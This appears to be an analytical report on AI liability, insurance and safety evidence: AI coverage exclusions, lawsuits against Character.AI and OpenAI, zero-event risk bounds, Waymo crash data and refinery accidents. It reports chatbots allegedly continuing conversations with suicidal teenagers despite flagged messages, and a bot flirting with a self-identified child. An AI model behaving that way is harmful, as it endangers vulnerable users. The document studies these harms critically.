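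Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Its exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. Carrier Management describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another removes only defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work.

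Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley's exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies removes coverage for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer could refuse a claim if the person suing the company merely alleged that AI played a part.

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed such requests during the year. But Phillips (2026) notes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that some of these insurers have not applied their exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. A Verisk executive who helped write the standard wording told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted it.

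An exclusion at least avoids moral hazard, because the company bears its own losses. It may also push companies towards safety standards, as Riedenstein argued, but only if companies that adopt them can get their cover back. Under a blanket exclusion, a retailer that tests its agent on thousands of past orders gets no more cover than one that doesn't.

Losses often fall on a company that could not have prevented them. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A small business whose insurance excludes the loss and whose contract has such a cap could have nobody to claim against.

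### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Their products differ a good deal:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Reported limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Cover depends on the agreed measure |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million per customer |
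| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses from AI systems | $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over companies' use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of data rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | Excludes users of other companies' AI services |

Munich Re's product ties payment most closely to what the system does. Suppose a lender's mortgage-screening tool has to classify at least 95% of applications correctly, and the insurer pays for certain losses if accuracy falls below that. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate how often the tool will miss the target, so a clean process audit would not help much if the tool kept misclassifying applications. CSIS says Munich Re has itself evaluated a mortgage tool it insures.

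But an accurate tool can still be unsafe. It could be right 96% of the time and make most of its mistakes on applications from one group of borrowers. The developer would meet the insured target, and the policy would give the developer no incentive to look for the pattern.

AXA XL covers companies that build or run their own generative AI models, but not companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. This restriction makes sense because an insurer can examine a customer's own model more easily than someone else's. But it excludes most businesses that use AI, including the shoe retailer that bought its refund agent from another company.

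Armilla chooses customers and sets terms as an agent for insurers at Lloyd's. Such agents may share in the profits, but the insurers normally pay the claims. That weakens Weil's case for letting insurers choose the auditors, because the agent may lose little if it misjudges a system.

Limits of $25–50 million are more than enough for a mistaken refund but far too small for the $200 million harm in the pharmacy example. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Losses above $300 million raise the separate problem of catastrophe cover.

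### What AI underwriters ask

Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, now makes customers answer set questions about how they govern AI before it offers cover. Trout and colleagues suggest a longer list of questions about both the system and the organisation. These include whether the AI agent can carry out actions or only recommend them, whether customers deal with it directly, how often staff overrule it, who is responsible for its risks, and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. Trout and colleagues think the questions about people may be among the most useful.

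If the developer of the refund agent had received this list, it could have answered that the agent pays refunds itself but can't exceed $100, that a named manager oversees it, and that it passed its tests in the spring. These answers are all true and relevant, and an underwriter might reasonably offer a discount. But the underwriter would not learn from them that the agent pays twice when an order is sent in two parcels.

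Trout and colleagues agree that questionnaires are not enough, and that customers often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. They want insurers to require tests, and compare four existing sets of AI standards by whether a company can pass without its system performing well. ISO/IEC 42001, which many process audits use, requires reliability testing but sets no minimum score. It does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes present as fact.

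The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's own standard, AIUC-1, requires passing scores on tests repeated every quarter and specific safeguards against hallucinations. An insurer relying on it would know something about how the system behaved under test. But the comparison's lead author, Trout, works for this company. Passing scores also need checking against insurance claims, and there has been little time to do that because the standard was first released in 2025. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of the same company asks whether outside verification will "devolve into box-ticking exercises".

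Even willing insurers may be unable to assess the most powerful models properly. CSIS cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because developers restricted access to some and public tests had become too easy. Gallagher Re wrote that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

An insurer that could examine the pharmacy agent properly would expect to pay $10 million in claims without the safeguard and $4 million with it, so a fair discount would be 60%, or $6 million. But discounts in cyber insurance usually reach at most 25%, which here would be $2.5 million. The safeguard costs $4 million, so a fully insured developer would still leave it out, even though the insurer had judged the risk correctly.

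The AI insurance market does not yet give most companies useful feedback on safety. Many pay premiums that do not take their AI into account, and others may soon have no cover for it. A few specialised insurers do look at how systems perform, which most process audits do not. But most of their products are new. Testudo launched its policy in January 2026, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. This record is too short to show whether customers who pay less also cause less harm.

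Exclusions will make that record harder to build. Suppose the refund agent's developer has professional liability insurance with an exclusion like Berkley's, and repays the retailer its $84,000. The developer has learned about the problem with split orders, but it can't claim the loss on its policy, so its insurer has no reason to ask the next developer about split orders.

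## Do lawsuits make products safer?

A developer whose insurance excludes AI can still be sued by the people it injures, and it must pay any damages itself. That ought to make it more careful, but economists have had trouble showing that it does. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, called the answer so far "maddeningly inconclusive".

### Damage caps and hospital injuries

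The best evidence comes from American hospitals. Many states have capped the "non-economic" damages, mainly for pain and suffering, that a patient can win for malpractice. These states adopted caps at different times, and other states never adopted one. If the threat of lawsuits makes hospitals careful, care should get worse in the states that adopt a cap.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) tested this in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. It measured safety with a federal agency's Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital records to count preventable harm, such as an instrument left inside a patient.

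Zabinski and Black compared the change in injuries in states that adopted caps with the change in states that left their law alone, a method known as difference-in-differences. Comparing each capped state before and after its cap would not be enough, because hospitals everywhere were changing. Suppose injuries fell from 10 to 9.5 per 1,000 patients in the capped states, but from 10 to 8.5 in the other states. The capped states would then have one more injury per 1,000 patients than we would expect.

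They found that safety got worse in the capped states relative to the others. The rates of most injuries rose gradually, including both those that often lead to lawsuits, such as instruments left inside patients, and those that rarely do, such as infections from catheters. This suggests that hospitals became less careful in general, rather than dropping only the precautions their lawyers no longer worried about. Relias Media, a publisher for hospital managers, notes that deaths did not rise.

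Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no sign that care got worse after states capped malpractice damages. They also studied the switch many states made from judging doctors against others in the same area to judging them against a national standard. Care seemed to improve where the switch demanded more of doctors, but didn't get worse where it demanded less.

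The two studies used different data. Frakes and Jena used a national survey that sampled roughly 1% of hospital stays, which makes it hard to detect changes in rare injuries within one state. The reforms they studied also go back to the 1980s, while Zabinski and Black looked at a single later wave. If hospitals become less careful only gradually after a cap, a study that doesn't follow them for long will miss some of the effect. On the other hand, Zabinski and Black studied only five states, and something else may have changed injury rates there at about the same time.

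Neither result is surprising if caps have little effect on what doctors themselves pay. Most doctors have malpractice insurance, and a claim may not raise their premiums by much. Frakes and Jena's other finding may be more useful for AI. In the pharmacy example, a developer could leave out a worthwhile safeguard because no other developer had it. Doctors seem to have responded when courts stopped accepting that kind of excuse. What courts count as reasonable care may therefore matter as much as the size of the damages.

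Outside medicine, some evidence suggests that limiting lawsuits can save lives. Rubin and Shepherd compared states' laws with their rates of accidental death, excluding car crashes, from 1981 to 2000. They estimated that limits on lawsuits were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They argue that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. However, one kind of limit was associated with more deaths, and states that limit lawsuits may differ from other states in ways the study couldn't adjust for. Still, the result is a reason for caution about strict liability for a technology that might prevent a lot of harm.

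### Playtex and toxic shock

The case of *O'Gilvie v. International Playtex* shows unusually clearly how a lawsuit changes a product, which studies of whole states can't do. Betty O'Gilvie, a Kansas woman, died of toxic shock syndrome in 1983 after using Playtex's super-absorbent tampons. Procter & Gamble had withdrawn a rival super-absorbent brand in 1980 because of the same illness, but Playtex kept selling its own.

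In 1985 a jury awarded the family about $1.5 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Playtex had put a warning on the box, as federal rules required, but the jury thought it inadequate. The judge then offered to reduce the punitive damages if Playtex stopped selling tampons containing the fibre at issue. Playtex agreed, and he cut them to $1.35 million. An appeals court later restored the full amount.

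We know why the company changed its product in this case, because the change was part of a bargain with the judge. But most companies change a product while a lawsuit is still going on, usually without saying why, and often under pressure from journalists and regulators too.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, cartoon characters or characters that users invent. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to one of its bots. The company's main changes since then look like this:

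| Date | Pressure on the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Shows a suicide helpline when users mention self-harm, and tightens filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Introduces a stricter model for under-18s, break reminders and disclaimers |
| Autumn 2025 | More families sue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
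| January 2026 | Kentucky sues | Agrees to settle five families' cases |
| October–December 2026 | States demand conditions on any sale | Files for bankruptcy and auctions the platform |

Character.AI's first safety changes came too soon after Garcia's lawsuit to have been built in response to it. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes the helpline message and the filters, which the company announced on 23 October 2024, as news of the suit was spreading. According to Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, the company said it had been investing in safety for the past six months.

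The work would then have started about two months after Setzer's death and well before the lawsuit. The company may have been reacting to the death, or it may have expected to be sued. Liability is supposed to influence companies even before anyone sues them, so the early start doesn't rule it out as a cause.

The December changes, which The Jordan Times reported, came within days of the Texas suit. The company can't have developed a separate model for teenagers in those few days, but it might have done so in the seven weeks since Garcia sued.

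Ending open-ended chat was a much bigger step. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced it on 29 October 2025 and cited questions from regulators as a reason. The company had many other reasons to act. The FTC was examining seven chatbot companies. California had passed a law on companion chatbots that month, and the day before the announcement two US senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Journalists had also found a bot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

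But some of this pressure started with the lawsuit. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that several states began investigating after Garcia sued. The lawsuit may have done more by alerting officials and reporters than by threatening the company with damages.

The FTC's inquiry also covered six other companies, which allows a rough comparison. If the inquiry alone had caused the ban, we might expect those companies to have done the same, but Character.AI said it was going further than its peers. This is weak evidence that the lawsuits explain why it went further, because Character.AI had built its business on the kind of conversation that worried regulators.

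Nobody has measured whether the ban protected children. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states argue that it covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get around it, and that it leaves out a feature called Stories. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Fortune that the ban does not change the design features that make users of any age emotionally dependent. A Berkeley bioethics professor worried that some teenagers might harm themselves when they suddenly lost their chatbots (KQED, *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*).

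The method that Zabinski and Black used in hospitals probably won't settle whether lawsuits make AI products safer. A damage cap in Texas affects hospitals in Texas, but an AI company usually sells one product everywhere. If one state makes lawsuits easier, the company will change the product for the whole country or not at all, so there will be no difference between states to measure.

### The bankruptcy and sale

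Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a story from CNN, reports that the company had agreed in January to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The company named legal costs as a cause of the bankruptcy, but Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without them.

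The company's figures support this. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, about $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even its best month would not have covered that computing bill, let alone staff or lawyers.

The sale shows how easily a safeguard can disappear. More than 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users through conditions on any buyer, including restricting minors' open-ended chats and checking ages by something better than a birth date the user types in. They noted that the company's ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of their nine conditions in the 48-page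 contract offered to bidders.

A firm called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer is committed to the company's safety standards and won't receive the accounts of users under 18. Withholding those accounts protects the data of children the company knows about, but it doesn't stop a new owner from letting children back in. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

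The company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the new owner will have a product that several families blame for deaths, but it could be made to pay only for new deaths.

### ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also promised parental controls, which it introduced about a month later. By the end of October it had also changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, as *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users* describes.

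The Raines' case is the best evidence so far that a lawsuit made an AI product safer. ChatGPT had been public for almost three years without parental controls, and OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued. But the lawsuit may not have been the only pressure on the company. Newspapers covered the death the same day, drawing largely on the family's complaint, and the FTC opened its inquiry two weeks later.

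So even if the lawsuit caused the change, we can't tell whether OpenAI feared damages or bad publicity. The difference matters to anyone who wants stricter liability, because stricter liability raises the damages, while even a family with a hopeless legal case could have attracted the same headlines.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the complaints, from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That may be the only reason, or the lawsuits may have made it easier to retire a model that some users loved.

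The lawsuits have continued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

This doesn't show that the new safeguards failed. People often sue a year or more after the conversations, so some of these cases involve older versions of ChatGPT. The number of suits, like the number of incident reports, also grows with use and attention, so it can't show whether conversations go badly less often than before. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its changes had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%, but this was its own measurement.

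### What other companies learn from a lawsuit

A lawsuit can make other products safer too, if other developers learn from it what went wrong. They could learn little from claims that were unrelated to safety, but there is evidence from medicine that claims do carry some information about it. *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk* (Black, Wagner and Zabinski, 2017) used public claims data from Florida and Texas and found that hospitals with more preventable injuries also had more malpractice claims. This is evidence against the view, common among critics of malpractice law, that claims have little to do with how good the doctor was.

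Very little harm leads to a lawsuit. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence sued. AI developers could learn from lawsuits which faults exist, but not how common they are.

With chatbots it is often unclear what the fault was, or whether there was one. OpenAI answered the Raines by arguing that ChatGPT had urged their son more than 100 times to seek help and that he had been at risk for years. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A suicide or a shooting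 usually has several causes, and an engineer could not learn from a jury's verdict how much the chatbot contributed.

Other cases will be easier to learn from. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication. If the logs contain the schedule, a neurologist can judge whether it was dangerous. Any developer could then ask its own model for a similar schedule and check the answer.

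A settlement reveals much less than a trial might. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. That ruling was useful to other families and a warning to other developers. But the case then settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it had led to Setzer's death, and the parties did not publish the terms.

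The settlement also limits what the public can learn from discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Courts usually let companies keep these documents confidential until someone uses them in open court, so if a case settles first, the most informative ones may never become public. A 1990 Florida law forbids the state's courts from issuing orders that hide a public hazard, but Garcia sued in federal court, where it is less clear that the law applies.

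Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Setzer died in February 2024 and his mother's case settled almost two years later, which is quick for a case of this kind. By then the company had been moving from building its own models to adapting open-weight ones to save money, so a verdict would have concerned a kind of model it was ceasing to build. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a July 2026 case that seems to involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT five months earlier.

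Some lessons from lawsuits still apply after a company changes its model. Letting a 14-year-old talk to a flirtatious character for hours is a product decision, and a newer model doesn't make it a better one. Lessons from a lawsuit about how one version handled a particular sentence will go out of date much sooner.

### What complaints have made public

Much of what the public has learned from these cases came from the complaints. A family can describe its evidence publicly on the day it sues, years before any verdict. The Raines alleged that OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued anyway.

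A process auditor might have confirmed that OpenAI had a moderation system and a policy of referring people to helplines, since both existed. The Raines allege that the system detected the danger but nothing effective followed. Their allegation and OpenAI's admission about long conversations suggest a test. Auditors could have a simulated teenager in distress exchange several hundred messages with the chatbot, and check whether it behaves as well at the end as at the beginning.

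Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI revealed company records showing more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025. Users of more than 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, had given an age under 18, and that doesn't count children who lied about their age. An outside auditor could have asked for this number at any time and learned that a safeguard for minors had to work for millions of people.

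A complaint presents only one side's evidence, though, and that side picks the worst parts. OpenAI had a strong reason to count the times ChatGPT gave good advice, but the Raines' lawyers had none. An auditor who read only complaints would also test only for harms that somebody can sue over. That auditor would miss errors like the refund agent's, because customers who received too much money won't sue.

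People can also find such faults without suing. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, had someone test Character.AI and rated it an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. The reporter who talked to the Epstein bot needed only an account and a message telling it she was a child.

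## What can be learned about catastrophes that have not happened?

The lawsuits against AI developers followed deaths, injuries or smaller losses. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so there have been no lawsuits, insurance payouts or incident reports about one. The absence of catastrophes is some evidence that the safeguards work, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is.

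### What a clean record rules out

Surgeons have a similar problem when a complication has never happened to any of their patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule that they credit to Hanley. If something has not happened in n patients, its risk is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can say that the risk of death is probably below 3%, but not that it is zero.

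The rule comes from a short calculation. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of n trials in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the risk were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 15 developer-years. The shortcut gives an upper limit on yearly risk of 3/15, or 20%, but Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 trials. The exact formula gives about 18%, so the record rules out a yearly risk per developer above that level but not below it. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of 15 developer-years without a catastrophe would still be about one in five. If it were 1%, the chance would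 be 86%.

Showing that each company's yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 developer-years, or 600 years for these five companies. Even a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 each would mean a catastrophe about once every 200 years among the five.

### Why the real position is worse

The calculation treats the 15 years as repeated trials of the same thing, but AI models change too fast for that. A model from the first year may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its safeguards. If only the latest year resembles the present, there are only five trials, one per developer, and the bound rises from 18% to 45%.

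The early years may also give a false picture of the trend. Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents' abilities have grown faster than their reliability, and that the worst incidents have become more serious. In 2022 a typical incident was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, as operations on different patients mostly are. But AI developers use similar training methods and copy one another's safeguards. Trout and colleagues also report that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments. If a flaw in a common training method would affect all five developers or none of them, their latest year is closer to one trial than to five. With one trial, the bound is 95%, so only probabilities above that are ruled out.

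Those harmed most by an accident may not be around to report it. A survey of open restaurants would find none that a fire had put out of business, and a developer ruined by an accident might have no staff or logs left to explain what happened. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find no such event, however high the risk was. Some philosophers call this an "anthropic shadow", and they disagree about how to correct for it. It matters much less for a disaster that kills a few hundred people, because plenty of others would survive to count the dead.

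### How the starting estimate decides the answer

A regulator usually wants a best estimate of a risk as well as an upper limit. A best estimate requires a starting estimate, which statisticians call a prior, and a rule for updating it as evidence comes in. With one common kind of prior, someone who starts at a risk of 1 in m per year and then sees n years without a catastrophe should end at 1 in (m + n), as if the starting estimate came from m earlier years with one catastrophe among them.

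Here is what three people would conclude from the same quiet record:

| Starting estimate of the yearly risk | After 15 quiet developer-years | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 3,002 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 3,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,015 | 1 in 4,000 |

The three people's estimates nearly agree after 3,000 years, but after 15 years the most worried person's estimate is still 60 times the most relaxed person's, which has barely changed. They could agree about every AI incident so far and still differ this much, so an argument between them has to be about their starting estimates and the reasons for them.

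Claiming to have no opinion doesn't solve this, because there is more than one standard way to express ignorance. Treating every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a starting estimate of 1 in 2, which falls to 1 in 17 after 15 quiet years. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 32 after the same 15 years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such neutral-looking priors can give conflicting results when an event has never happened. It recommends using all the available information to choose the prior, because "it is better to be candid than conservative".

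Using the 95% bound as a cautious estimate causes trouble too. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose an AI agent has ten parts, and testers run the whole agent 100 times without any part failing. The 3/n rule gives each part a risk of up to 3%, and combining the ten gives a risk of up to 26% that at least one fails. But the whole agent also passed 100 tests, so applying the rule to it directly gives a risk of up to 3%, and an auditor could honestly report either number.

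Insurers' formula for weighing a customer's own claims works the same way, so it gives a clean record little weight when claims are rare. For AI catastrophes, the information has to come from other sources, such as tests of what models can do, evidence of how often safeguards fail, and a detailed account of how a disaster would unfold. A process audit provides little of this. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a release policy and has never had a catastrophe gives a regulator almost no reason to change its estimate of the risk.

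### Where the record does settle the question

Self-driving cars once seemed to face the same difficulty. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate). That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them.

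Companies started carrying passengers anyway, and accumulated miles faster than a test fleet could have. By the end of June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which it says is still too few to compare deaths. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they have already provided an answer:

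| Evidence | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis of its crash reports | 271 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 82% fewer with any injury |
| Insurers' safety institute, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |
| Insurance claims | 25 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property damage claims |

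Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Someone who initially thought the cars were more dangerous than human drivers would have to change their mind.

Waymo analysed its own record, but it used crash reports that the government requires and published the data so that others can repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a crash-testing body founded by American car insurers, made its own check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. It found that Waymo did 68% better than human drivers overall, but the result varied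 by city. Waymo did 76% better in Phoenix, 35% better in San Francisco and 4% worse in Austin, where it had driven much less.

Insurance claims come from the people a car has hit, so Waymo can't leave out an embarrassing one. The insurance group Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare injury claims against Waymo's cars with those against other cars, and found 92% fewer over 25 million miles. The reduction was still 90% in a harder test that compared Waymo only with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. An earlier Swiss Re study had found no injury claims, but it covered only 3.8 million miles. Some people had claimed by 25 million miles, so the earlier result did not show that the risk was zero.

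Waymo uses these crash figures to check whether its safety process works. Before releasing new software, the company tests it against its own criteria and prepares a "safety case", a structured argument that the software is safe enough to drive without a person. If the company had been approving software without properly checking it, the failures would have been visible in the injury figures.

Even robotaxi crash data has gaps. Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions, because each version alone would have too few to analyse. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, where it has driven only limited miles, and its main cities get little snow. According to IIHS, other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS also says the federal data is too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

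Waymo also studied fatal crashes without waiting for its own cars to have them. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its software would have done in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this method needs past crashes to reconstruct, and there are no past AI catastrophes.

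The refund agent could be judged much as Waymo was, because mistaken refunds are common, a bookkeeper can count them, and the retailer knows how often its human staff make the same mistake.

### Injury rates and explosions

Smaller failures would be useful evidence about catastrophes that have not happened if both had the same causes. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in the 1930s that this was true of workplace accidents. He estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. On this theory, a company that prevents cuts and sprains will also prevent deaths.

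An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's official report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Workers had overfilled a piece of equipment with flammable liquid, and the control room display did not show them that liquid was going in. Everyone who died was in or near contractor trailers that BP had put close to the unit, one of them 121 feet away.

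BP's injury rates had been improving before the explosion. Afterwards, the company appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its refineries. Izundu reported that the panel found BP had emphasised personal safety but not process safety, and had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that both were acceptable. Process safety here means keeping dangerous chemicals under control and is unrelated to process audits. Handrails lower the injury rate by preventing falls, but they don't stop anyone from overfilling a tower.

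The refinery had plenty of relevant warnings before the explosion. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* notes that the unit had a long history of releases and fires. Its system for venting flammable material had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and the refinery investigated only three of them. In both 2003 and 2004, outside auditors found weaknesses in how the refinery investigated incidents, and so in how it learned from them, but the company did not fix the problem in time. The CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that executives in London had seen audits and studies of the refinery's problems but did too little and acted too late, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

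At the start of its report, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that time without an accident may make people complacent, and that "people can forget to be afraid".

Five years after Texas City, the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people and caused one of the largest oil spills in history. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The next year Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history by its statistical measures, which included the rate of recordable injuries.

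The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Companies use it to choose contractors and judge managers. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) tested how well it measures safety performance.

If a firm has one such injury in 200,000 hours, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 per 200,000 hours. If it has two the following year, its manager may have to explain why injuries doubled, although chance could easily account for the difference. Chance could also explain why a firm with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has nearly twice the injury rate of one with 24 in 6 million.

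The researchers then studied 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They estimated that 96–98% of the variation in injury rates was random, and found that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate was a reasonable guide to its future one. They also found no association between injury rates and deaths.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because deaths are rare even at ten companies over 15 years and the study could have missed a modest link. It is better evidence against relying on the injury rate than against Heinrich's theory, since a manager won't find a link in last month's figures if 15 years of records don't show one.

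One problem with the injury rate is that it counts a cut needing four stitches the same as a death, and leaves out a near miss that could have killed someone. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes looking at the controls on the most dangerous hazards instead. For example, an inspector might count how many people working at height have a harness attached to something solid. This can be repeated every week and doesn't require anyone to fall.

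### How close each event came

Some small failures do give warning of large ones. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Cooling water escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they found the valve in time, so the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a plant with a similar reactor, but the valve stayed open for more than two hours and about half the core melted.

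The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by setting up a program to look for such warnings. A review committee had recommended something similar the year before the accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works:

1. Plants must report certain events to the NRC. Reviewers set aside about 85% of the reports because they clearly posed little risk.
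2. For the rest, an analyst may use a computer model of that particular plant, which lists the combinations of failures that could damage the core and how likely each is. The analyst changes the model to match what happened.
3. The model then gives the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, it gives the extra risk while the equipment was out of use.
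4. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes it.

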